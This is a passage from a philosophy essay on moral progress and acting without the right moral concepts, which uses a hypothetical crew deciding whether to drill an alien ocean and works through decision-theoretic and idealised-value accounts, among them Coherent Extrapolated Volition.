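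Functionalist views, on which morality is a human invention that serves a purpose, face a similar difficulty. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, points out that on these views a change is progress if it helps morality serve its purpose better, so nobody has to know where progress will end. She also mentions the worry that functionalism might approve norms that seem immoral, and assumes that some version can avoid this. Whether drapetomania counts as an improvement depends on the version. If the purpose is only smooth cooperation, it might count, because the diagnosis might have helped planters cooperate with one another. David Velleman thinks the purpose is to make people intelligible to each other. By that standard "sexual harassment" is an improvement, because it helped people understand why women left their jobs. Drapetomania made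 people less intelligible, because it replaced a reason that anyone could understand with a symptom.

Queloz also points out that losing a concept can be progress. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2024), the abstract of one of his talks, describes people who lose confidence in a concept and, with it, the knowledge they had through using it. Someone who gives up the concept "chaste" can no longer sincerely judge which acts are chaste, but she may judge people better without it. Likewise, the crew might do well to stop asking how many individuals the ocean contains, even before they have another question to replace it.

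### Asking those affected

Unlike these tests, a procedure that Philip Kitcher proposes requires asking the runaways. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) sets out his three conditions for an ideal conversation about a moral problem. Everyone the outcome might affect takes part, they all have the best available information, and they regard one another with sympathy and as equals. A change in moral practice is progress if it would survive an indefinite series of such conversations.

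Drapetomania would fail the first test, a conversation among everyone affected, held with full information and real sympathy, because the people Cartwright diagnosed would explain why they had fled slavery. "Sexual harassment" does better, although the conversation also includes bosses and male co-workers. They would probably agree that nobody should have to sleep with a boss to keep her job, but they might still dispute when a workplace becomes hostile. The test may therefore support the core of the concept without settling every later extension of it.

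Nobody held such a conversation in Louisiana in 1851, but people could have come closer to one than they did. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in 1838 and published an account of his life in 1845. He described earning wages in a Baltimore shipyard and having to hand over every cent at the end of the week. A reader who wanted to know why people ran away could have read the book. But a firm believer in Cartwright's disease could say that Douglass had the disease, and that his reasons for running away were symptoms of it.

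Buchanan and Powell explain why those in power are so bad at listening. People who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge the abilities and troubles of its victims, partly because they never deal with them as equals. Buchanan and Powell cite a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from a French aristocrat to her daughter. She begins as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, all of them her neighbours. She approves of the punishments as a good example to people who throw stones into gardens. Injustice can also make its own excuses seem true. If a society bars a group from education, for example, the group's members get little chance to show what they can do.

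This suggests a check that people could have made in 1851, which is asking who gains from a concept and whether the people it describes can answer back. The check is not conclusive, since the women who coined "sexual harassment" also hoped to gain from it. But the men they accused could reply in court and in the newspapers, whereas the law in Southern states did not let enslaved people testify against whites. Elizabeth Anderson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, doubts that good arguments are usually enough to correct this kind of blindness. She thinks it has often taken protest, and sometimes violent resistance, to make people reflect instead of rationalising.

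### A different "ought"

All these tests use evaluative words such as "error", "need" and "improvement", and so far we have assumed that everyone means the same thing by them. Eklund's example of communities with "ought" and "ought*" casts doubt on this.

Suppose that two ships reach the ocean, one from each community. The first crew conclude that they ought not to build the barrier, and the second that they ought* to build it. They agree about the gel, the patterns and even vell, and each crew accept that the other has applied its own word correctly. As Eklund argued, neither crew can ask which word people ought to be guided by without already using one of the two. The answer need not be the word used to ask, since people might do better, by the standard of "ought", if they stopped thinking about what they ought to do. But the question is still not neutral, and introducing a further word,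 such as "better", only raises the question of which community's word that is.

*More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes a real case with a somewhat similar structure. In 1700 a person in Ireland might belong to both the Irish and the English settler communities. The Irish called one town Doire Colmcille, after Saint Columba, and the settlers called it Londonderry. Each name implied a view about whose town it was, and she had no neutral name for it. She could still find her way there, but a person who had learned both "ought" and "ought*" would be worse off, because the two words would direct her to different actions.

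A realist can respond that only one of the words marks a real division in the world. Compare the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. People could say many true things with "grue", but they would be grouping together things that aren't alike. The realist thinks that "ought*" may be like this, so that its users speak truly and still miss what matters. This partly explains what it means for one concept to be better than another. But the second crew can ask why they should guide their lives by the word that marks the real division. If the realist answers that they ought to, he is using his own word again. He can insist that nobody who fully grasped what "ought" refers to would ask for a further reason, but the second crew will probably say the same about "ought*".

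A realist can also reply, as in the Moral Twin Earth debate, that words with the same practical role refer to the same property. If so, one crew has made a mistake.

An anti-realist can accept that no neutral question exists and deny that anyone needs one. For an expressivist, saying that our concept is better is a way of taking a stand, which people can do from within their own moral outlook. Kitcher, who rejects the idea of a moral reality waiting to be discovered, thinks of progress as moving away from problems rather than towards a goal. Each community can find out whether it has solved the problems that troubled it, and both can make progress without ever meeting. But neither can say, except in its own terms, that the other has failed to see something. For example, if the first crew's children grew up using "ought*", they would call the change a gain*, even though their parents would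 call it a loss.

I don't think this undermines the verdict on drapetomania, because Cartwright did not have a different "ought". If he had, he could have said that slaves had every reason to run away and that masters ought* to catch them, and he would not have needed a disease. He needed one because he and his critics agreed that a sane person's objections matter. Taylor's method depends on such agreement, and he admits that reasoning cannot settle a dispute where there is none. Most historical disputes about moral concepts are probably more like the one over drapetomania than the one between the two ships, but a dispute with aliens might not be.

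### When nobody can be asked

The ocean can't take part in Kitcher's conversation. A member of the crew could speak on its behalf, but she could raise only complaints she has the concepts for. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* discusses a related problem among human beings. When a group has fully accepted its limited place in society, nobody complains, so the conversation has nothing to consider. Kitcher recommends that societies review such restrictions periodically anyway, but the paper objects that if the procedure is the only standard of progress, it gives no reason for a review nobody has asked for. We almost always learn that something is wrong because someone tells us. If that is right, the procedure would never have drawn attention to the ocean.

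Some of the procedure's conditions still help. The crew can make sure they have the best information and that those who would gain from the barrier don't decide alone. They have particular reason to be careful because they are naming the reactions of a being they want to study. This makes their position closer to Cartwright's than to that of Farley and Wood, who were naming something that happened to people like themselves.

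Queloz's test can still show that the crew need a concept like vell if they care about the ocean for its own sake. But it can't show that vell is the concept they need, because they are unsure about the ocean's good, and a concept could suit them very well while leaving that good out.

MacIntyre's and Taylor's tests hold up best because they compare an earlier and a later view held by the same people. The crew discovered that they had confused dividing the ocean with cutting it off from its past, an error they could recognise without asking the ocean. The word vell therefore describes what happens better than their old talk of killing. But this doesn't settle whether they should mind what happens, and the two crews who disagree about that may both be free of confusion.

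Olmsted's joke also works without testimony. If the crew say the ocean's patterns don't matter because they last only a few weeks, they can ask whether they would accept that reason from a visitor to Earth who wanted to experiment on mayflies, or from a much longer-lived visitor who wanted to experiment on the crew. If they wouldn't, their reason is special pleading.

Drapetomania also had a fault that people could have noticed without hearing from a single runaway. Nothing a slave did could count as an objection. If she stayed, that confirmed she was content. If she sulked, she was falling ill, and if she ran away, she had the disease. A court that hears a harassment claim, by contrast, can find that the accused did nothing wrong. The crew can check their own concepts for the same fault. If they call the closing of the gel a "probe reflex", they should be able to say what the ocean would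 do differently if the probe were harming it. If they can't, they have a reason to distrust the concept, even though they still don't know what the ocean stands to lose.

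## How should one act before the concept exists?

The crew may never find the concept they need, and meanwhile they have to decide what to do. Suppose the ocean's deeper layers contain a compound that would make a valuable medicine, and the crew can reach it only by drilling. They have checked for pain, killing and every other wrong they know of, and found no sign of any. They still suspect that drilling might wrong the ocean in some way they have no concept for.

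### Uncertainty about views one can state

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a method for acting when one doesn't know which moral view is right. The decision-maker has a credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. If the theories' ratings are comparable, she multiplies each theory's rating of an act by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total.

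In one of their examples, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She could spend it on malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or on campaigns against battery cages, which would let 380 million hens live outside cages. She is 99% sure that freeing the hens from cages would have no value, but thinks there is a 1% chance that each hen's better life is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns are then worth 38,000 healthy human years in expectation, so she should buy nets.

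But if she learned that the hens did matter, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million human years. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out whether they matter before she decides. Advice that was right 90% of the time would be worth about $2.3 million, but at 70% it would be worth nothing, because she would buy nets whatever the advice was.

She can make these calculations because she can state the view she is unsure about. The crew can do the same for the familiar criteria of moral status, but they can't list a view that depends on a concept they lack. If their credences in the listed views add up to 1, they have in effect given every other view a credence of zero. MacAskill and colleagues allow theories to be only partly specified, so the crew could add "some view nobody has thought of". But that entry includes no value for drilling that they could multiply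 by their credence.

### Making room for a new view

Decision theorists say that a person's awareness grows when she comes to consider a possibility she could not consider before. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, contrast this awareness growth with the usual Bayesian account of learning, in which new information rules out some possibilities and a person divides her credence among the rest. When awareness grows, the set of possibilities gets larger. Columbus presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but he could not have considered that he might discover a new continent.

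In Karni and Vierø's model, a possible state of the world specifies what would follow from each available act. If the crew can drill or leave the ocean alone, and each act either causes pain or does no harm, there are four possible states. If they become aware of one more consequence, there are nine, and five of these involve the new consequence. To give the new states some probability, the crew have to take it from the old ones. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, they should reduce the old states' probabilities in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same.

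Suppose the crew have a credence of 0.6 that only sentient beings have moral status and 0.4 that all living things do. Then someone describes a new kind of moral status, and the crew give it a credence of 0.25, a figure invented for this example. That leaves 0.75 for the old views, so their credences fall to 0.45 and 0.30. The rule keeps the ratio between them at three to two, but it doesn't determine how much credence the new view should get.

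Keeping the ratio seems sensible if the new idea has no bearing on which of the old ones is right. But Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it often does. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the ratio has changed without your being irrational.

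The same thing could happen with moral views. Suppose the crew took the view about living things seriously mainly because it seems wrong to fell an ancient forest for no reason. If the new kind of moral status explains this better, they should take most of the new view's credence from the view about living things. Their credences might end up at 0.55 for sentience, 0.20 for life and 0.25 for the new view.

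One defence of the rule divides the change in credences into two steps. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a person who, on becoming aware of something new, first keeps the old ratios between her credences and then updates in the ordinary way. Her final credences can therefore have different ratios even though she has followed the rule. Steele and Stefánsson reject this kind of defence as artificial, because the second step would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning. In the party example, you have seen nothing new since your partner went into the house. One could reply that you are updating on what you saw earlier, now that you have another explanation for it.

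*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) also separates two stages, but it puts revising what one is aware of before applying any rule for extending one's beliefs. This order suits the crew, because a new kind of moral status need not rule out the old ones. Since sentient beings and beings of the new kind may both have moral status, the crew should first divide the view about sentience into a version that includes the new kind and one that doesn't. They can ask which credences to keep in proportion only after doing this.

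All these proposals concern what to believe once someone has thought of the new view. The crew have to decide about drilling before that.

### To drill now or later

Suppose that drilling now gains 10 units of value and drilling in thirty years gains 7, because patients will go without the medicine in the meantime. There is a probability *p* that drilling does an unrecognised wrong, in which case it also loses 100 units, whether the crew drill now or later. If they wait and discover that drilling is wrong, they won't drill.

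| | If drilling does no unrecognised wrong | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Drill now | 10 | −90 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 7 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then drill | 7 | −93 |

The expected value of drilling now is 10 − 100*p*. If waiting is sure to reveal the truth, its expected value is 7(1 − *p*). Waiting is therefore better when 93*p* is greater than 3, or when *p* is above about 3.2%, so a fairly small suspicion justifies giving up nearly a third of the benefit.

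But the crew may learn nothing in thirty years. Suppose *p* is 5%. Drilling now is worth 5. Waiting is worth 6.65 if they learn the truth and only 2 if they don't, since they would then drill with the same risk for a smaller gain. If *q* is their chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 2 + 4.65*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above about 65%. That is a demanding condition, given how much trouble the crew have had so far.

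They may also learn something false. If the thirty years always produced a verdict, waiting would be worthwhile only if that verdict were right more than about 85% of the time. And as with the advice that was right 70% of the time, a verdict has no value if it can't change what people do. If the expedition's sponsors will insist on drilling whatever the verdict, waiting only delays the medicine.

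When *p* is above 10%, drilling now is worse than never drilling. The crew then lose nothing by waiting, even if they are unlikely to learn anything.

### Where would the numbers come from?

The main objection to this calculation is that the crew have no basis for either *p* or the 100. They can't estimate how likely a wrong is, or how bad it would be, if they have no idea what it is.

The philosopher Laurie Paul raises a similar difficulty about becoming a parent. She argues that people can't make the decision rationally in the usual way, because they can't know what having a child will be like until they have one. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, reply that a prospective parent can ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would value the result. If she isn't sure, she can average the possible answers,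 weighted by how probable she finds each one. If the crew think a more aware version of themselves would be equally likely to put the loss at 40 or at 160, they should use 100.

This explains what the 100 means, but the crew have little evidence for it. Unlike prospective parents, who can watch their friends have children, they know nobody who has the missing concept. Steele and Stefánsson also restrict the principle to changes that make a person more aware without making her less enlightened in some other way. Crew members who compare the ocean's loss to amnesia and those who compare it to the end of a conversation would probably disagree about which changes qualify.

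One could instead try to infer the numbers from people's choices. In Karni and Vierø's (2016) theory, a person's choices reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover something unknown, and how much she values consequences she can't imagine. If an explorer refuses to drill although every consequence she can describe favours it, she must be giving some weight to consequences she can't describe. But her refusal only shows how cautious she is, and she wanted to know whether she is too cautious.

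Past experience may give some basis for *p*. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson note that people apparently learn to recognize situations where they are more likely to have overlooked a possibility. For environmental interventions, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose the rule that unexpected things sometimes happen and are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer to draw on narrower groups of similar decisions. Someone changing careers, for example, might expect both moderately bad and moderately good surprises.

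MacAskill and colleagues write that every past generation has committed tremendous wrongs because of false moral views, and that it would be extremely surprising if ours were the first with even broadly correct ones. This is a good reason to think we are wrong about something, but the crew can't use it to determine whether they are wrong about drilling.

For that, they would have to choose which past cases resemble theirs. If they compare drilling with commercial whaling, which many people once thought harmless and now condemn, they might put *p* at 50%. Drilling now would then be worth −40, and waiting for a certain answer 3.5. If they compare it with growing bacteria in a dish, they might put *p* at 1%, which makes drilling now worth 9 and waiting 6.93. They can't tell from what they know about the ocean which comparison is better. The record of past cases also includes only the wrongs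 that people have since recognised, so any rate based on it may be too low.

The size of the loss is a bigger problem, because it has no obvious upper limit. If the loss is *L* instead of 100, waiting for a certain answer is better when *p* is above 3/(*L* − 7). That threshold is about 0.03% for a loss of 10,000, and about three in ten million for a loss of ten million. Whatever nonzero probability the crew choose, some possible loss is large enough to rule out drilling. The same reasoning would rule out landing, using the radio or taking photographs, since each of these might also do an unrecognised wrong. It would even rule out leaving, in case the ocean has come to depend on the crew.

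Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate a person's choices. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that weighing moral theories by credence inherits this problem from ordinary expected value theory. One possible remedy is to cap how much value can be at stake. But the crew would have to set the cap before they knew what they might destroy, so it would be as arbitrary as the figure of 100.

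Another reply is that drilling, like the probe, might also do unimaginable good. If the crew have no more reason to expect the harm than the good, perhaps the two cancel out and the crew should go by what they know. The calculation would then no longer rule out every action. But the harm and the good may not be equally likely. An unplanned hole in an animal or a machine is much more likely to damage it than to improve it, because a working system can go wrong in many more ways than it can get better. If the ocean is a working system of that sort, drilling is more likely to harm it than to help it, but this argument doesn't apply to taking photographs.

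So the calculation shows what the crew's decision depends on, though it can't settle what they should do. Two explorers who disagree about drilling can use it to find out whether they disagree about how likely drilling is to be wrong, how serious the wrong would be, or what the prospects are of learning more.

### Four kinds of caution

The crew could refuse to drill until they had evidence that drilling was harmless. This precaution doesn't require them to estimate *p*, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want the medicine. But if nobody could ever meet that burden, the rule would forbid drilling permanently, and patients would go without the medicine. Someone also has to decide what counts as evidence of harmlessness. If the crew only repeat their tests for pain and killing, they will satisfy the rule without learning anything about the wrong they were worried about.

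A less demanding rule would require precaution only after a warning sign, such as the ocean repeatedly repairing a change that had seemed harmless. Under this rule, the crew could use the radio, but they would not detect a wrong that provoked no reaction.

The crew could also restrict themselves to acts they can undo, as McKay recommends for Mars, so that they can put things right if they later acquire the missing concept. But they may not know what they have to restore. They can take down a barrier and let the gel merge again, but if its patterns have lost all connection with the earlier ones, they have undone only the change they were tracking. Some wrongs also leave nothing to repair, as when someone reads your diary and puts it back exactly where it was. Reversibility protects the ocean from lasting damage, but drilling might still harm it in a way that ends when the drill comes out.

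A small trial does less harm than full drilling if the harm depends on the size of the hole. Suppose a narrow test shaft would lose only 1 unit if drilling is wrong, and would show at once whether it is. If *p* is 5%, the expected loss from the trial is 0.05, and the crew then have a 95% chance of gaining 10 by drilling. The plan is therefore worth about 9.45, much better than either drilling now or waiting thirty years.

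Both assumptions are doubtful. A needle in the wrong place can kill an animal just as a spear can, and if it is wrong to enter the ocean at all, drilling even a narrow shaft commits the full wrong. A trial can also give false reassurance, since the ocean might tolerate one shaft easily and collapse after a hundred. And the crew can learn from a trial only if they notice the important effect. They should record far more than they think they need, so that someone with a better concept could reread the records without drilling again.

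Finally, the crew could drill half the ocean and leave the rest alone. If both the gain and the possible loss are proportional to the area, this doesn't help. At *p* = 5%, drilling half the ocean is worth 2.5, while drilling all of it is worth 5. Setting an area aside makes more sense if the last untouched region is worth more than the first one the crew spoil, as it would be if something could recover from a small remnant. It also gives the crew an untouched area to compare with the drilled half.

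However, the reserve does not compensate the beings in the drilled half, just as sparing a neighbour's house would not compensate a man whose own house we had burned down. It may not even be possible to divide the ocean this way, because its slow patterns cross the whole planet and drilling on one side may affect them everywhere. Microbes living in separate pockets under the Martian surface would be much easier to protect with a reserve.

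### A Prime Directive for microbes

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that if there is life on Mars, "we should do nothing with Mars", because the planet belongs to the Martians, even if they are only microbes. In The Conversation, Kelly Smith traces Mariomania to this remark and compares it with the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, which forbids Starfleet personnel to interfere with alien life and culture, even to save their own lives.

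Smith imagines a future in which scientists have studied the microbes for a long time and answered their most pressing questions. People could then benefit greatly from a project, such as making Mars habitable, that would harm or destroy the microbes. He argues that humans have an especially high moral value, while it is unclear whether microbes have any beyond their usefulness to us. In his view, we should look for a compromise but favor humans if we have to choose. He adds that a strict ban would probably rule out exploring Mars, since every mission carries some risk of contamination.

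Smith also thinks that rules without exceptions fail in practice. In *Star Trek*, the crew sometimes obey the Prime Directive with terrible results, as when they refuse to cure a plague devastating a planet, and at other times they invent excuses for breaking it. He expects that if we write unrealistic ideals into our treaties, officials will find ways around them too.

This is a strong case against a permanent ban, at least for microbes. Biologists know a great deal about bacteria on Earth, and nothing they have learned suggests that bacteria can be greatly wronged in a way we have no concept for. Martian microbes might be different, but decades of study would probably turn up some sign of it. The case is weaker for the ocean, which resembles nothing that anyone has studied. Smith's scenario also assumes that scientists have answered their most pressing questions, but the crew could answer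 theirs and still miss the question that matters morally.

A defender of a strict rule could say that it is for people who have reason to distrust their own judgement. The crew want the medicine, so if the rule allows exceptions for good reasons, they will tend to think theirs are good enough. A simple rule is also easier to follow without the missing concept. The Prime Directive protects the "normal and healthy development" of alien life, but nobody knows what healthy development would be for the ocean. People can follow Sagan's "do nothing" without knowing that. Such a rule can still allow harm, as the plague shows, and people who can't recognise harm to the ocean are no better at recognising when it needs help.

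Smith wants a strong precautionary principle in our first dealings with Mars, if only because the microbes would be so valuable to science. So he and a moderate defender of the ban could agree on what to do at first and disagree about when to stop. The crew might settle that in advance by forbidding drilling for thirty years and requiring a new decision at the end. A fixed date would make it harder for people who want the medicine to cut the study short, or for people who fear drilling to extend it indefinitely. But if the crew learns nothing in those thirty years, with *p* at 5% they will have given up 3 of the 5 units they could have expected from drilling at the start.

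## Would idealised versions of ourselves have the right concepts?

If the thirty years pass and the crew learn nothing, they can still ask what they would decide if they knew everything about the ocean and had unlimited time to think. People often correct their wishes by learning more. In an example from Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), someone wants to see a man hanged, but loses the desire on learning that he is the defence attorney and not the accused. The extra information seems to have improved the person's attitude.

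Some philosophers build a theory of value on such cases, holding that what is good, or good for someone, is what people would want after enough improvements of this kind, such as fuller information and longer reflection. The values they would then hold are their idealised values. If the theory is true, there can be a right answer about the barrier even though the crew lack the concept they need, because the answer depends on what their idealised selves would say. But their idealised selves would presumably need the concept too, and it isn't obvious that they would have it.

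### What a better-informed self would want

John Stuart Mill thought the better of two pleasures was the one that people who had experienced both would prefer. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth applied a similar test to right and wrong. On his view, to call an act right is roughly to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent.

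Richard Brandt defined "good" by a procedure rather than an observer. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt called a thing good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this procedure, she repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the information that could affect her desires. That information comes from the science of her day, publicly available evidence and logic.

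One problem is that so much information would change the person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. That self would like a hard problem to work on, but this has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton (2003), in *Facts and values* (first published in 1986), avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. He says a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no mistakes in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends. The mathematician can then want a hard problem to work on without wanting one for the labourer.

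Railton's account concerns what is good for a person or a group, and he leaves moral value aside. Applying it directly to the ocean means asking what the ocean would want itself to want if it were fully informed, which makes sense only if the ocean can want things. The crew will have to ask what better-informed versions of themselves would want them to do, and that is closer to Firth's question than to Railton's.

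### A version for everyone

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a version for the whole of humanity. He wanted to know what goal to give a very powerful AI, and he didn't trust any programmer to write down the right moral principles. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and he calls working it out extrapolation.

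The AI would act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed, and it would extrapolate and interpret them as people would want it to. A strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that could replace itself if people turned out to want something else.

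He also named three ways extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person's idealised wishes could go several ways. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealised wish to the person as he is now. The person would readily agree with a wish at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

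A person who lacks a concept is further from an idealised self who has it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. To say what an AI should do, he would have to answer "moral questions he doesn't know how to ask", and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the future Freds who could answer them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a grid-based simulation will eventually die out. The hunter-gatherer can't have that goal without concepts that came much later. If his idealised self had it, we could say either that learning more had revealed what he wanted or that it had turned him into someone who wanted something else.

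### All the facts, in which concepts?

The man who wanted a hanging had every concept he needed and was mistaken only about who was who. But if the crew were given a supposedly complete list of the facts about the ocean, written in their own concepts, it would record every movement of the gel and every truth about pain, killing and damage, and still leave out any fact that can't be stated without the missing concept. Brandt's procedure would have the same gap, because it relies on the science of the day, which can't include a concept that nobody has. Similarly, one of Hofweber's thinking integers could know everything that integers can state about numbers and still believe that no number gives 1 when doubled.

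The list could instead use every possible concept, but it would then be endless and mostly worthless, since for every useful word like "green" there are countless words like "grue". The idealised explorer would have to know which entries to use. She would also need a mind that could hold concepts no human can have, if there are any, and the crew might then have no more reason to follow her than to follow an alien.

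Velleman raises a related objection to Brandt. The same facts can be represented in different ways, and what a person comes to want may depend on how she represents them. So there may be no single answer to what she would want if she had the facts vividly in mind. In a familiar example, a patient wants an operation when told that nine in ten patients survive it, but not when told that one in ten dies.

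Idealisation removes the problem when a person has both descriptions and can derive each from the other. A perfectly rational patient, for example, would see that the two statements are equivalent. But the crew's description is "the gel is now in two parts", and they can't derive from it a description that uses a concept they lack.

If the physical facts settle all the others, a perfect reasoner with a complete physics of the gel could perhaps check any description that someone gave her. But she would still have to think of the right description, or go through the endless list of them, and then have some reason to care that it applied.

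### Many lives in one mind

The idealised explorer could have experienced each of the different lives she might lead beside the ocean, as well as knowing the facts about them. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the standpoint this requires a "birds-eye point of view", because it would include every point of view a person would have in her different possible lives.

Rosati and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argue that no such standpoint is possible. As Shemmer summarises the argument, the idealised self has to compare what an event is like from conflicting points of view. To do this she has to occupy them all at once, but occupying one rules out occupying another. An explorer who sees the ocean for the first time may be overwhelmed by it. After thirty years she may know every current and feel at home. She can't have both experiences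 together, because she can only have the first while she lacks the knowledge that the second depends on.

Sobel also thinks that the limits the theory removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). People value a friendship partly because they have one life and can't be close to everyone. A being who had lived every life open to her might not value anything in the same way.

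A defender could let the idealised self live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before the next begins, and then give her back all the memories. This avoids the contradiction. People who have lived in both a city and a village do compare the two, and we often trust them more than people who know only one. But remembering a first sight of the ocean differs from seeing it for the first time. The self who compares the memories must also have some temperament, and the memories don't determine which one she should have. She may find the thirty years dull if she is restless, or the first day merely frightening if she likes to feel at home.

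Rosati also doubts that such a self would have any authority, because a person who learned what her fully informed self wanted could deny that this self was really her. Rosati isn't sure how much weight to give this objection, and she allows that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for it. She has a related complaint that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies that those motives include the person's ideals. The theory could then take account of an explorer's wish to become someone who notices what matters in the ocean, but several of her possible selves may each be sure that they have noticed it.

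Shemmer proposes that a fully informed self may give only advice that he could in principle justify. The person advised needn't be able to follow the justification, as long as someone they have good reason to trust could. He motivates this limit with a case in which the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. That self wants his ordinary counterpart to convert too, but converting would be unreasonable for the counterpart, who has been given no reason to.

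This limit suits the crew better than requiring them to understand everything. Their idealised selves could tell them to leave the ocean alone for a reason that only a trusted expert could grasp. But if the reason depends on a concept that no one they trust can acquire, the advice doesn't count, even if it is right. Shemmer accepts a similar drawback. He thinks this version of Railton's account is coherent and gives definite answers, but doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by a person's good.

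### Ecology first or neuroscience first

Suppose an explorer could become fully informed in either of two ways, which differ only in the order of her lessons. Either way, she learns all of ecology and neuroscience, and everything about the ocean that can be stated in their terms.

If she learns ecology first, she spends years studying lakes and reefs. She finds that a lake can recover from small shocks, but that a large shock may push it into a poorer state from which it doesn't return. She comes to call such a lake damaged, whether or not anything in it suffers. When she turns to the ocean, she sees that the barrier would permanently destroy the planet-wide patterns, and concludes that it would damage the ocean. When she later learns from neuroscience that the ocean has nothing like pain, this seems to her no more relevant than the fact that lakes have no pain.

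If she learns neuroscience first, she finds that a great deal can change in a brain without bothering its owner, and that patients are badly off when the change hurts them or takes away something they care about. The ocean's patterns carry traces of its past, so she sees a mind of some kind, but one without pain or wishes. The barrier changes what goes on in this mind, but the change bothers nobody. When she later studies ecology, she decides that people call a lake damaged because they and other animals depend on it.

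The difference comes from two principles:

- E: it is bad when an organised living system breaks down for good, even if nobody minds.
- N: nothing is bad unless some subject minds it, or would mind it.

Each principle is plausible to someone who hasn't yet accepted the other. Suppose the explorer accepts any plausible principle that fits with what she already believes. If she studies ecology first, she accepts E and then has to reject N, and if she studies neuroscience first, she accepts N and then has to reject E. Either way, she follows the same rule and ends up with the same facts and consistent beliefs, but she opposes the barrier in one case and permits it in the other.

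An ideal reasoner may not follow this rule, and would instead reconsider the first principle when she learned the second. But to compare the principles fairly, she needs a sense of how plausible each one is, and her years among lakes or brains have shaped that sense. The two selves might still come to agree if they talked for long enough. The example is invented, and it shows only that full information and consistency don't rule out the possibility that the order of learning would still matter after unlimited reflection.

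Both selves might also be wrong because they rely on ideas people already had about lakes and brains. One sees the ocean as a damaged system, and the other sees it as a mind without pain. If what matters in the ocean is neither of these, both selves might miss it whatever order they learned the existing sciences in.

### No official version

Ngo argues, as part of his case for moral indefinability, that there is no canonical idealised version of a person, and that different interpretations of "idealised version" could lead to a very wide range of ethical beliefs. He adds that even if idealised reflection makes sense, it only passes the problem on to the idealised self, who might accept his arguments and decide that ethics can't be made precise.

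A supporter of idealised values could answer by saying which idealised version of ourselves counts. Carlsmith, who has leaned towards the theory himself, examines three ways to do this and finds problems with each.

One way to choose how to idealise a person is to find a procedure that is best whatever she thinks. Giving her full information is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't tell her how to resolve conflicts among her values, such as how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition about a case. Also requiring her to be calm or empathetic seems to build in a value judgement, and the facts about the world don't explain why calm reflection is better than passionate reflection.

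Another option is to use the procedure the person favours now. But an explorer may be torn between procedures, and if her present opinion settles which one to use, she can't be wrong about it. Some people would also choose a way of reflecting that fixed their beliefs early and kept them from ever learning the truth.

Finally, one could use the procedure she would favour once idealised. This is circular until we know how to idealise her, and her approval afterwards isn't enough to justify a procedure. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well believe afterwards that the brainwashing had improved her values. The ecologist and the neuroscientist would probably each recommend her own education too.

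Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny mirrors and computes something he has no concept for. The galactic self says it is a little like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the galactic self tells him this would be an enormous mistake.

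The crew would face much the same choice with the wiser visitor, but if she is detecting something that exists independently of her judgment, other visitors' verdicts can help show that she is reliable. On the theory Carlsmith is discussing, the galactic self has nothing to detect, because its attitudes are supposed to make things valuable for him. He therefore can't check those attitudes against the truth, and can only ask whether he should listen to that self.

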